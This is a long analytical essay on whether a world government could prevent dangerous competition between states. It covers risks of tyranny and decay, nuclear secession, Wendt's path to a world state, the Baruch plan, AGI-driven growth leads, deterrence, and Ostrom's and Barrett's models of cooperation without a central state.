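Immanuel Kant gave the classic warning in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a single power ruling all nations would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. John Rawls agreed two centuries later, predicting either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions and peoples kept fighting for their freedom. Kant's highest ideal was still a world republic of free and equal citizens, but he recommended a looser federation of free states because he saw no way to create that republic under the conditions of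 his time.

Part of Kant's argument depends on distance, which mattered more when orders travelled by horse and sailing ship. A modern government can send orders to almost any town on Earth within a second. This technology would reduce the risk of anarchy by making a distant government less feeble, but it would also increase the risk of despotism by making that government better at watching people.

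The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that people who did not feel part of one community would obey a world government only if it used authoritarian methods. The philosopher Michael Walzer doubts that a global state would allow the separation that some cultures and orthodox religions need to survive. The political theorist Nancy Kokaz argues instead that global capitalism already erodes local communities and that only a global state would be strong enough to protect them. Her argument fits the case for using a world government to stop competition, since competition tends to eliminate small cultures. However, the government could later choose to stop protecting these communities, and they would have no one else to turn to.

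The usual reply to Kant is federalism, in which a written constitution would give the world government a short list of powers and leave the rest to states. In his essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin answers that such limits tend to erode. Central power has grown in the United States, Canada and Australia, especially during crises, and politicians often defend federalism only while it suits their party. He grants, though, that many countries would be more centralized without federalism. The three federations he names are still free countries, so growth in central power does not by itself lead to despotism.

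### A tyranny with no rival

The economist Bryan Caplan worries about a worse outcome, a totalitarian world government. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he observes that totalitarian governments have usually had freer neighbours, whose prosperity made the regimes' subjects discontented and led their officials to doubt the regime. Somin adds that such neighbours sometimes overthrow the regime, as the Allies overthrew Nazi Germany. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so its subjects could not compare their lives with anyone else's, and no foreign army would come to help them.

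Caplan also thinks that totalitarian regimes have been weakest when power changed hands. Soviet and Chinese rule softened after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed. Technology could remove this weakness by extending the ruler's life, screening successors for loyalty and making plots much easier to detect. Caplan puts the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more at 5 per cent. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. He admits that these are guesses, but the last figure is 250 times the one before it, which shows how much he thinks the risk depends on having more than one country.

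A world government that began as a democracy could still become a dictatorship. Somin imagines a world democracy with a 1 per cent chance of succumbing to dictatorship in any given year, which amounts to about a 63 per cent chance over a century. He adds that the yearly risk might be higher, because most of the world's people have little or no experience of stable democracy. But a constant yearly risk is a pessimistic assumption, because democracies that survive their first decades tend to become more secure. Dictatorship is also milder than totalitarianism, which Somin considers far less than 50 per cent likely within a century or two of a world government's founding.

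One safeguard against tyranny is to divide control of military force. If provinces kept their own armies, as Wendt's scheme allows, a would-be dictator would have to win over many commanders instead of one. But those armies would also make it easier for a province to break away or shelter a forbidden practice, so the world government would be less able to stop competition. It is hard to see how any design could provide both full control and full protection from tyranny.

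### Decay and the loss of exit

Hanson thinks that a world government could go wrong even without a tyrant. Firms, legal codes and large software systems all tend to accumulate rules and special cases until they work badly, and healthier ones then replace them. A world government would have no rival to replace it and no outside threat, so it could survive for a long time while making people worse off and have little interest in improving.

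Hanson also expects such a government to promise more than it can deliver and to underestimate local complaints, since nations today owe some of their unity to a common enemy. Size itself may be a handicap. Large countries have large internal markets, which ought to make them more productive than small ones. If they are no more productive overall, something else about them must be worse, and government is a plausible candidate. He advises people who want a world government to delay it and first work on better ways of running large organizations. A failed first attempt might put everyone off the idea, and a later, better attempt would be more likely to last.

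A decaying world government could still be a permanent tyranny, because it could keep its police effective while everything else deteriorated. If the police decayed too, the government would fall and competition would resume. Either outcome would defeat the purpose of creating it. The obvious defence against decay is to keep some competition within the government, for example by letting provinces try different schools, taxes and health systems and copy whichever work best. But this would not expose the central institutions to competition, and Hanson's concern is with those institutions.

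Somin wants to preserve the same kind of discipline for the sake of individuals. Throughout history, people have escaped corrupt or oppressive governments by emigrating, which he calls voting with one's feet. People choosing where to live have a reason to become informed because their decision matters. A single ballot almost never changes an election, so most voters sensibly don't learn much about the issues, and a world government's policies would be even harder to follow than one country's. People could not escape a bad world government by emigrating, and they would struggle to use their votes well.

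He concedes that a world government might abolish border controls, making it easier to move between provinces than it is now, but he doesn't count on this because many national governments restrict internal migration. Freedom to move would also help only with matters that the provinces decided for themselves.

The competition that punishes bad governments also produces evolutionary futures, which makes this disagreement, and the whole subject, difficult. Somin opposes the 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational firms proposed by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, because he wants governments to keep competing for business. Someone worried about an evolutionary future could describe the same rivalry as a collective action problem in which each country gives up revenue it would rather keep. A world government would have to suppress some kinds of rivalry and preserve others. Tax rates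 are an easy case because a mistake costs money and a later parliament can reverse it. Rivalry over who can build the most obedient workers is more dangerous because those workers might be in the majority before anyone recognized the mistake.

### Secession in a nuclear-armed world

A province might also try to leave and take nuclear weapons with it. The political scientist Luis Cabrera raised the possibility that people who hurried to build a world state to protect against nuclear war could end up with endemic secessionist conflict instead. Pavković examines how four other writers deal with secession and finds a gap in each proposal.

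The economist James Yunker would let members of his Federal Union of Democratic Nations leave peacefully and keep their own armed forces, including nuclear weapons. This avoids a war over secession, but it does not immediately reduce the nuclear danger and relies on trust to do so over time. It would help even less against an evolutionary future, because a member has the most to gain from leaving when it is ahead in some forbidden practice, which is exactly when the others would need to restrain it.

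The sociologist Amitai Etzioni would let his proposed Global Safety Authority kill people in order to destroy the nuclear weapons of a state that refused to give them up. He argues that the right to live outranks national sovereignty. For practical reasons, he exempts Russia and the United States. Pavković objects that even a justified attack could lead to a nuclear exchange and kill the majority it was meant to protect. The two states Etzioni exempts are also the ones most able to cause such an exchange.

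Schell relies on the threat of general rearmament to deter states from leaving, but this works only if the state that leaves has something to lose. A country facing defeat and occupation in a conventional war may prefer to build and use nuclear weapons whatever its neighbours do afterwards. Wendt hopes instead to remove the motive for leaving. In his world state, citizens would feel part of a single community that fully recognized their national identities, and secession would be a crime handled by the police. Pavković replies that people who share an identity can still quarrel bitterly over how to live, for instance over whether to keep patients on life support. If a region stopped paying its taxes because of such a quarrel and the world state sent troops, the region might break away to defend itself.

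Completely disarming the provinces before any quarrel began would do more to prevent a nuclear secession than any of these proposals, but it would also remove the independent armies that might stop a dictator.

### The danger of having no such authority

These objections count against a world government only if the alternative, a world of separate states, is better. Thomas Hobbes thought it was. He argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that individuals must submit to a sovereign to escape the misery of lawlessness, but he did not ask states to do the same. He thought the lack of a ruler above states caused less misery, because states protect their subjects' work even while they quarrel with one another. Deudney pointed out that nuclear weapons weakened this argument, because a state can no longer guarantee its subjects much protection.

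Bostrom extends the point to technologies not yet invented. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. By a lucky fact of physics, nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made one by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably not have survived the discovery.

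The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few will cause destruction even if it harms them too. Civilization would need extremely effective policing to prevent mass killing by individuals, and effective global governance to prevent states from striking first or from each adding a little to a shared disaster.

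Somin argues that global problems do not require a world government. Five powers produce most greenhouse emissions, so an agreement among them could achieve a great deal even if smaller states did nothing. This argument works for emissions but not for a weapon that anyone can build in a kitchen, because someone could build it in any country without effective police. Preventing this would take effective police everywhere, which does not strictly require a world government, but it is hard to imagine holding every state to that standard without something close to one.

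Bostrom describes what such policing might involve, including a device worn by everybody, with cameras and microphones, that uploads its recordings for AI systems to check. He recognizes that somebody could use such a system for tyranny. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and nobody can know how many black balls are in the urn. Somin argues that if a small chance of catastrophe justifies precautions against dangerous technology, it also justifies precautions against a global dictatorship.

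The two dangers differ in how easily people could recover from them. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Survivors of such an event could rebuild, though a worse one might leave no survivors. A tyranny that kept its goals for millions of years would allow no recovery. A government created to guard against black balls would therefore be more worth the risk if its founders could later dismantle it. That option is less available for a government meant to prevent an evolutionary future, because the competition could resume as soon as the government was gone.

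## How a world government could come about

Over the last few thousand years, political units have become fewer and larger. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt 2003) cites anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. This could be part of a longer trend that Assadi describes. The most complex living things were once single cells, then simple multicellular organisms, then animals with specialized parts, and then groups such as ant colonies and wolf packs. People likewise went from small bands to farming towns, to empires such as Rome, and to a world economy dominated by one or a few superpowers. If the top level of organization keeps rising, the last step is a world government.

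The same history also supports the opposite forecast. Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. In Carneiro's figures, the number fell from 600,000 to 200 in 3,000 years, which means it halved about every 260 years. At that pace, 200 states would take another 2,000 years to become one. The number rose in the twentieth century, mainly because colonies became independent. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now.

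A falling number of states also doesn't show whether the process will end at one state or at five. In many past mergers, a strong community absorbed a weak one. The last merger would have to join large powers that could each ruin the other, and the trend includes no example of that. The trend shows that people can govern on an ever larger scale, but predicting a world government also requires a reason why the remaining powers would unite.

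### Wendt's five stages

Wendt, who guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, thinks there are two such reasons. The first is that weapons keep getting more destructive. States have no authority above them, a condition international relations scholars call "anarchy", so each has to protect itself. Better weapons may win the next war, so when one state develops them, its rivals have to match them.

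Fear of war alone would not be enough to create a world government. Nuclear powers can deter one another, so they may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Wendt also sees a problem with the idea that frightened states would create a common ruler by contract. No state can safely disarm until the ruler exists to enforce the contract, and the ruler's own soldiers would have no higher power to protect them from each other.

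His other reason, which he takes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, is that people and groups want recognition. To recognize someone is to accept that their standing limits what one may do to them. People often risk their lives for recognition, so Wendt puts the desire for it on a par with the desire for safety. He thinks unequal recognition doesn't last, because those who are denied it resist, and because a master gets little from the respect of a slave he considers worthless. Groups that recognize each other as equals gradually come to see themselves as parts of a larger group.

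Wendt's account starts with a "system of states", in which every state treats the others as enemies without rights. A strong state may conquer a weak one, but the conquered people will eventually try to break away unless the conqueror accepts them as equals. Evenly matched states wear each other down until they agree to coexist. Wendt sees this as a stylized version of what led to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

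The states then form a "society of states", in which they accept one another's right to exist but still fight limited wars, for instance over territory. Soldiers have less reason to die in these wars because their nation's survival is no longer at stake. As weapons improve and wars cost more, people put more pressure on their leaders to stop fighting.

If the leaders do stop, the result is a "world society", whose members settle disputes peacefully but have no duty to help each other. A revolution could bring an aggressive government to power somewhere, and its victims might have to face it alone. Wendt imagines three states, A, B and C, where A and B are at peace and C threatens B. A has a reason to defend B, because a victory for C would put a hostile army on a border that A no longer has to guard.

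Under "collective security", such help becomes an obligation. But each state keeps its sovereignty, so it can still leave, rearm and decide that some foreigners no longer count. Wendt argues that recognition is incomplete if the other side can withdraw it at will, and that individuals and small states will keep demanding enforceable recognition. The great powers have the least to gain from this, but he expects them to give way as smaller countries band together to balance them and as destructive weapons spread to weaker states and groups.

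The last stage is the world state, which could prevent its members from leaving. Wendt accepts that states may skip stages or slide back. He says that even if the Axis had won the Second World War, its subjects would either have broken up the empire or gained equal standing inside it.

Yunker (2015) writes in *New Thinking on an Old Dream* that scholars had cited Wendt's article dozens of times, but none had explicitly endorsed it. Shannon (2005) argued in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that calling a world state inevitable contradicts constructivism, Wendt's own school, which holds that people make the international order through their ideas and so could make it differently. Wendt had tried to leave room for choice by arguing that people determine how and how quickly a world state forms, but not whether it does.

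Wendt's theory is also hard to test, since he can count any reversal as temporary. He admits that nobody inside history can observe its end, and suggests studying how existing states formed and running computer simulations. I think the weakest step is the consent of the great powers. If dangerous weapons spread to small states, a great power might respond by disarming them or by improving its own defences, neither of which requires it to share power. Wendt's argument also assumes that increasingly destructive wars do not end civilization before the process is complete.

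### A prediction from several theories

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, Jebari and Adler (2025) rely partly on Wendt to predict a "world system of governance", meaning any set of global institutions that makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes with an authority that members accept as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier. A world state would qualify, but so would a worldwide version of the European Union, which Assadi would probably classify as strong multilateral coordination.

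The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If the risk stayed that high every century, it would reach 84 per cent over a thousand years. Humanity can therefore expect a long future only if something permanently lowers the risk. Jebari and Adler argue that a world system would do so.

They find support for their prediction in three schools of thought. Realists hold that states under anarchy care mostly about survival, and after 1945 some of them concluded that nuclear weapons would force states to unite. The constructivist support is Wendt's argument about recognition. Liberals believe that trade makes war more expensive and creates a need for common rules and courts. The political scientist Robert Keohane adds that international institutions are harder to set up than to maintain, so states tend to keep them. Liberals also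 expect democracy to spread, and democracies rarely fight one another.

The agreement among the three schools is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jebari and Adler draw on the members of each school who predict unity. John Mearsheimer, a prominent realist, doesn't predict it. He argues that international institutions only reflect the interests of powerful states, and that oceans prevent any one state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler answer that satellites, long-range drones and nuclear-powered fleets have made oceans much less of a barrier, but they leave his objection about institutions for the liberals to answer.

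They support their guess that unification would take centuries rather than millennia by noting that world trade grew from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022. But nearly all of that growth had happened by 2008. The spread of democracy has also become less certain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes serious backsliding since the optimism of the 1990s.

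According to Assadi, Hanson suggests a less formal process, in which the global elite he sees forming slowly turns into a kind of world government. There might be no founding treaty. Very different countries already have similar rules on human cloning, for example, although no world authority requires them. But a country gives up little by banning cloning. Shared opinion would probably not be enough to make every country ban a useful weapon, since a country that did so may lose a war, and the elite would need some means of forcing a government that refused.

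Most existing global institutions can't enforce their decisions directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries develop civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it has no army. Assadi says that such institutions would become a world government if they gained that power.

A movement that does not exist yet could also push for world government. Someone in AD 600 wondering whether one state would ever control the whole Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia and the Byzantine Empire. Little more than a century later, a caliphate based on a new religion ruled most of the region. Assadi warns that forecasts of world government could miss a new ideology in the same way.

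### Two attempts at union

In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form a permanent alliance, with a congress to settle their disputes and a joint army to attack any member that defied it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational and that such a union would last forever if it existed for a single day. But he was sure the princes would not agree to it without a revolution, which might do more harm than the union could prevent.

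Thirty years after Rousseau wrote this, the American states agreed to something similar, following a revolution of their own. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, and changing the Articles required the consent of all thirteen. Rhode Island alone blocked a 5 per cent import duty in 1782. The 1787 convention avoided this problem by letting the new Constitution take effect among the first nine states to ratify it. Rhode Island held out until 1790, when it joined by a two-vote margin while Congress was considering a bill to cut off its trade.

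Countries that wanted a world government could unite as the American states did, starting with the willing ones and penalizing those that stayed outside. But those states had just won a war together and feared the European empires around them, while a world union would have no outside enemy. Rhode Island was also small enough to pressure with a trade ban, which would not work on a nuclear power with a billion people. If two or three such countries refused to join, the union would be a large alliance rather than a world government.

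The countries that won the Second World War faced this difficulty in 1946, when the United States had the world's only atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and could send inspectors anywhere. Permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto the punishment of violators. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

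The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which all countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before discussing controls, with the veto left in place. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its bomb project under Baruch's plan while the Americans were still armed, and the Soviet proposal would have made the Americans give up their bombs before they could check whether anyone else was building them. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

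Baruch's authority would have controlled the most powerful weapon in the world, though it would not have governed trade or settled border disputes. Soviet leaders feared that the West would control the authority. Yunker quotes a Soviet jurist, E. A. Korovin, who complained that supporters of a world parliament wanted a voting majority that could "dictate their will to the rest of mankind". Stalin had also ordered a large bomb programme in 1945, so perhaps no version of the plan would have satisfied him.

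Many people still hoped for a full world government. In 1947 a congress of world federalists in Montreux, Switzerland, called for one with its own armed forces, taxes and ownership of atomic development. By the time the Korean War began in 1950, according to Yunker, only the most stubborn optimists thought it could happen soon. The memory of Hiroshima had not been enough to unite the great powers, but their failure to unite in the first years of the Cold War is weak evidence of what they might do in a friendlier period.

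### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The political theorist James Burnham thought a world state could arise only through conquest. The conqueror would need to be much stronger than everyone else combined, and Assadi suggests that faster economic growth might give one country that much of a lead. By his figures, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and turned the country from a marginal political power into a leading one. He thinks a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent, roughly the share of China or the United States today, to 95 per cent.

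The figures for Britain look too generous. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates are widely used, put its share of world output at about 1 per cent in 1500, long before the first factories, about 3 per cent in 1700 and a peak of around 9 per cent in 1870. According to Silicon Canals's report of his numbers, all of Western Europe produced 33.5 per cent of world output in 1913, so a 15 per cent share for Britain would have been nearly half of that. Including India and the other colonies would take Britain above 15 per cent, but it acquired most of their output by ruling them. All these numbers are rough. Maddison says in *The World Economy* (2003) that the most comprehensive evidence for the centuries before 1820 is about population, so estimates of income involve a lot of guesswork.

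Going from 15 to 95 per cent would also be a far bigger change than Britain's. What matters for conquest is the ratio between the leader's output and everyone else's. At 15 per cent the ratio is 15 to 85, or about 0.18, and at 95 per cent it is 95 to 5, or 19, which is about 108 times as high. If the leader's growth rate stays a fixed amount g above the rest of the world's, compounded continuously, the time needed is

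t = ln(108) / g

With a lead of 10 percentage points a year, this comes to about 47 years. No large country has kept up such a lead for so long. China had a lead of perhaps 6 or 7 points in its fastest decades, and at that rate the same change would take around 70 years. On Maddison's estimates, Britain's ratio rose about threefold between 1700 and 1870, an average lead of 0.7 points a year, and at that rate the change would take nearly 670 years. Assadi adds that a country could also pull ahead because its rivals stagnated. If the others stopped growing and the leader continued at 3 per cent, the change would take about 156 years.

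AGI might produce a much larger lead. If machines could do all the work, a country could use their output to build more machines, which would produce still more. Assadi notes that some conventional economic models allow growth to speed up enormously in this case, though economists are generally more doubtful of this than futurists. Davidson (2025) explains in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* that economies growing at the same constant rate keep their relative sizes, but when growth keeps accelerating, whoever started first pulls further ahead.

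Suppose two countries of equal size go through the same acceleration in growth, one a year later than the other. While output grows by 3 per cent a year, the leader is only 3 per cent richer. Once output doubles every year, the leader is twice as rich. The leader produces 99 per cent of their combined output only if output grows 99-fold within the one-year gap, which means doubling about every 55 days. If the gap is only three months, output has to double every two weeks. A long head start can make up for a lower peak growth rate, and a very high peak growth rate can make up for a shorter head start, but if both are modest, the leader won't get far ahead.

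Davidson concludes that the leader in AI could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output, but, in Forethought's summary, "only if it was trying hard to do so". Selling its best AI systems and machines abroad would speed up its rivals, so trying hard would presumably include restricting exports. Davidson also considers space resources, which could matter because growth on Earth must eventually slow. Rivals could then catch up unless the leader had already taken something they could not get.

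Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, describe the main disagreement about whether such a lead would last. One view is that AGI will spread like earlier technologies, with rivals copying it and investing in it, so the lead will shrink and only the speed is uncertain. The other is that AGI is different enough for the leader to entrench its position permanently. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* takes the second view, arguing that spies and leaks work at human speed while an economy run by AI could move much faster. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

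That last condition assumes a lot. Davidson looks only at the economics and, as he says in the version published by Forethought, sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force. The leader could get ahead without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. But its rivals could see the same growth figures, and if they expected to be powerless in ten years, they would have a reason to intervene while they could still win.

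### Why a rich country might still be unable to conquer

A coalition that produced most of the world's output might still not control the world. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's by Assadi's figures, and closer to a sixtieth by the Bank of Korea's. But North Korea has far more political influence than the size of its economy suggests, because it has nuclear weapons and could bombard Seoul with artillery. Assadi thinks a coalition with only 5 per cent of world output might hold off one with 95 per cent in the same way.

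Deterrence works here because it depends on how much damage the weaker side can do, and the attacker's wealth doesn't by itself reduce that damage. If the attacker would lose three of its largest cities by invading, the invasion has to be worth more to it than those cities. Getting richer may even make the attacker more cautious, since it has more to lose. To gain control through wealth, it would have to buy something that removes the threat.

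A reliable missile shield would be one example. Assadi says that if only one nuclear power had one, it might be able to conquer the world with its own nuclear weapons, since nobody could strike back. The shield would have to be extraordinarily good. If a rival launched 300 warheads, a shield that stops 99 per cent would let through three on average. With a shield that stops 99.9 per cent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one warhead got through, assuming each interception succeeds or fails independently. An undetected flaw could also make all the interceptors fail together, or the rival might smuggle a bomb in by ship.

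If every country had a perfect shield against nuclear weapons, those weapons would no longer deter anyone, and a country with superior conventional forces might be able to conquer the rest. So a purely defensive device can make conquest easier if it protects the attacker from retaliation. Defence prevents conquest only if it protects territory against every kind of attack a conqueror could use.

Defence of that kind would make an economic lead much less useful. Suppose both sides spend the same share of their output on their armed forces. If attackers have to outspend defenders by 19 to 1, a country with 95 per cent of world output has just enough. At 99 to 1, it needs 99 per cent, which would take another 16 or 17 years at a growth lead of 10 percentage points. A strong enough defensive advantage would therefore rule out conquest unless one country outgrew the others by an implausible margin.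 It would also weaken the case for a voluntary union, because states that felt safe would have less reason to accept a common government. Assadi's first and third conditions, a world government and a strong defensive advantage, are therefore partly incompatible, although states could still unite for reasons other than safety.

Technology that favours attack has the opposite effect, since a conqueror would then need only a modest lead in wealth.

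## How agreements hold without a world government

States that neither unite nor conquer one another may still be able to restrain competition by agreement. Hardin's overgrazed pasture is the standard example of a collective action problem. As Assadi reads him, however, Hardin assumed that only the state could save a commons, either by managing it directly or by dividing it into private property and enforcing the owners' rights. If that were true globally, only a world government could solve the world's collective action problems.

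The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought Hardin had overlooked what the users of a commons can do for themselves. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) imagines herders who write their own contract and hire someone to enforce it. The enforcer has only the power the herders agreed to. The herders do most of the monitoring, because they use the same meadow every year and see what their neighbours do. A distant official would have to guess how many animals the meadow could feed, pay inspectors, and make sure the inspectors did their job.

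State control can also destroy an arrangement that already works. In parts of Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, villages had long limited how much wood people took from the local forests. Governments nationalized the forests on the theory that villagers could not manage them, but hired too few foresters to enforce the new rules. Where they paid the foresters very little, bribery became common. As a result, anyone could use forests that had been open only to the villagers.

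### Taking turns in Alanya

Ostrom's example of a commons without state management or private ownership is the inshore fishery at Alanya, on the south coast of Turkey, where about 100 fishers worked. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently, and the competition was raising everyone's costs. Members of the local cooperative, to which about half the fishers belonged, began experimenting with ways to share the spots and took more than a decade to arrive at the present rules.

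Each September, the fishers meet at a coffee house. According to the SES Library, a collection of case studies on shared resources, a master fisherman lists the named fishing sites and everyone who wants to take part. Any licensed fisher may join, whether or not he belongs to the cooperative. The sites are far enough apart that a net at one does not keep fish from reaching the next. The fishers draw lots for their starting places. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and west from then until the season ends in May. The fish migrate in the opposite direction to the boats, so the rotation gives every boat an equal chance at them.

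A fisher whose turn it is at a good site gets there early in the morning, so anyone who tries to take his place will run into him. The other fishers support him because they want the same protection when their turn comes. The few violations have been easy to settle at the coffee house.

Kaivanto (2018) analyses such lotteries as a "correlated equilibrium", in which everyone follows a shared random signal because doing so is their best choice as long as the others do too. Suppose a good site is worth 10 and a poor one 4, and two boats that both go to the good site quarrel and end up with 3 each. A boat that draws the poor site should accept it, because it earns 4 there and would earn only 3 by going to the good site. If the boats take turns, they average 7 each.

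Assadi writes that this system needed no outside power, which is true of the daily enforcement. But the fishers also deposit their list with the mayor and the local gendarme every year, and national law gives cooperatives authority over "local arrangements". The fishers could presumably call the police if an armed gang tried to take over the fishery, whereas states that agree to share something have no comparable authority to turn to.

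Ostrom then compared systems that had lasted much longer, including mountain pastures in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation networks in Spain and the Philippines. She identified eight features they tended to share. The resource and the group entitled to use it had clear boundaries. The rules suited local conditions, and the users could take part in changing them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and rose with repeated offences, and there were cheap ways to settle disputes. Governments respected the users' right to organize, and large systems consisted of smaller groups nested inside bigger ones.

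Several of these features carry over to global agreements. States write their own treaties, no higher government can forbid them to organize, and they can fit the rules to each member's circumstances. Boundaries are harder to enforce, because the fishers can turn away an unlicensed boat but nobody can shut a country out of the atmosphere. Monitoring is also harder, because the fishers catch cheats while they work, whereas a government can run a forbidden laboratory without other governments ever seeing it. Small penalties may not deter a great power, and the International Court of Justice can judge a dispute only if the states involved accept its jurisdiction. Groups of states can be nested inside larger groups, but the largest group has nothing above it to support it.

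Ostrom also lists reasons some groups never escape the trap. Their members may be unable to communicate or trust each other, powerful members may profit from the present situation, or outside changes may come too quickly for the group to adapt. The last is a particular concern for agreements about technology. The fishers had ten years to improve their rules while boats and nets stayed much the same.

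The internet shows that decentralized coordination can work on a much larger scale. Assadi points out that its networks route traffic through a shared protocol, although no central authority can force them to. But a network that abandoned the protocol would mostly cut itself off, so networks have little incentive to leave. Coordination is harder when participants can gain by breaking the rules.

### When cheating does not pay

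The standard model of such a case is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries have promised each other to give up a weapon. If both keep the promise, each receives a reward R of 3 per round. If only one cheats, the cheater gets the temptation payoff T of 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets the punishment payoff P of 1. In a single round, each country does better by cheating whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore cheat, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

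If they expect to meet again, each can promise to cooperate until the other cheats, and never again after that. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. A country that always keeps its promise gets R/(1 − δ) in total. A country that cheats gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay if

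δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, so a country will keep its promise if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

The calculation assumes that the other country notices the violation at once. If cheating stays hidden for five rounds, the cheat collects 5 in each of them, and δ⁵ must be at least 0.5, which requires a δ of about 0.87. Suppose a round lasts a year. A government that discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, and sees a 10 per cent chance each year that a war or revolution will end the agreement, has a δ of 0.97 × 0.9, or about 0.873, which is barely enough. If it could cheat unnoticed for ten years, it would need a δ of 0.93, and the agreement would fail. Better verification could therefore save an agreement even if governments became no more patient or honest.

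Retaliation also has to be believable. In the example, a country that stops cooperating forever reduces its own payoff from 3 to 1, so after a violation both sides would prefer to forgive and start again. A country that expects to be forgiven has little reason to fear retaliation. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, finds that a country with plenty of renewable energy gains less by breaking its promise to limit emissions, but also has less reason to retaliate by burning more fossil fuel when others break theirs. Harstad concludes that if the main difficulty is getting countries to invest in clean energy, the best self-enforcing climate treaty may have to penalize those that invest too much.

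Permanent retaliation is also dangerous when inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly report a violation in one round out of a hundred, the agreement will last 100 rounds on average even if nobody cheats. Suspending cooperation for only a few rounds would make the agreement more durable but deter cheating less. The agreement also cannot have a known final round. Both sides would cheat in that round because they would have no future cooperation to lose. Neither would then have a reason to comply in the round before it, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round.

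### Why large treaties tend to achieve little

When there are many countries, one of them can also refuse to join and enjoy the benefits of what the others do. The economist Scott Barrett has worked on this problem for decades, and Barrett (2010), in *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies*, sets out a simple version. There are N identical countries, and country i reduces its emissions by qᵢ units. Adding up all the reductions gives Q, and the country's payoff is

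πᵢ = bQ − cqᵢ²/2

Here b is what each country gains from a unit of reduction anywhere in the world, and c determines how quickly a country's cost rises as it reduces more. To keep the arithmetic simple, let b and c both equal 1, and suppose there are 190 countries.

If 190 countries each act alone, each reduces emissions by one unit, because another unit would cost it more than the benefit of 1 it would gain. The world total is then 190 units. If all the countries acted together, each would count the benefit to all 190 and reduce emissions by 190 units, for a total of 190², or 36,100.

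Now suppose that k countries sign a treaty. Each counts the benefit to all the members, so it reduces emissions by k units, while every country outside the treaty still does one. A member that leaves goes from k units to one, which saves it (k² − 1)/2. The other k − 1 members have one country fewer to think about, so each of them does one unit less. World reductions fall by k − 1 units because of the leaver and by another k − 1 because of the members that remain, and the leaver loses 1 for each of these units. Its net gain from leaving is therefore

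(k² − 1)/2 − 2(k − 1) = (k − 1)(k − 3)/2

A country gains 1.5 by leaving a treaty with four members, so the treaty doesn't last. A treaty with three members can last because a country gains nothing by leaving it, but no larger group is stable. Different values of b and c would change the size of the gain, but not the number of members at which a country starts to gain by leaving. The three members reduce emissions by three units each and the other 187 countries by one, for a total of 196. The treaty adds six units to what countries would do on their own, whereas full cooperation would add 35,910.

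Patience does not help here, unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, Harstad explains that a country that cares more about the future gains more from joining an agreement, but also gains more from letting others do the work.

Barrett warns against taking the number three literally. In a repeated version of the game, every country can join, but each has to do less as the membership grows. He concludes more broadly that such a treaty will probably improve only a little on having no treaty. Barrett had earlier used a different model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) and found that the number of countries able to cooperate fully depends on the problem. Three may be too many for some problems, while even 200 is few enough for others.

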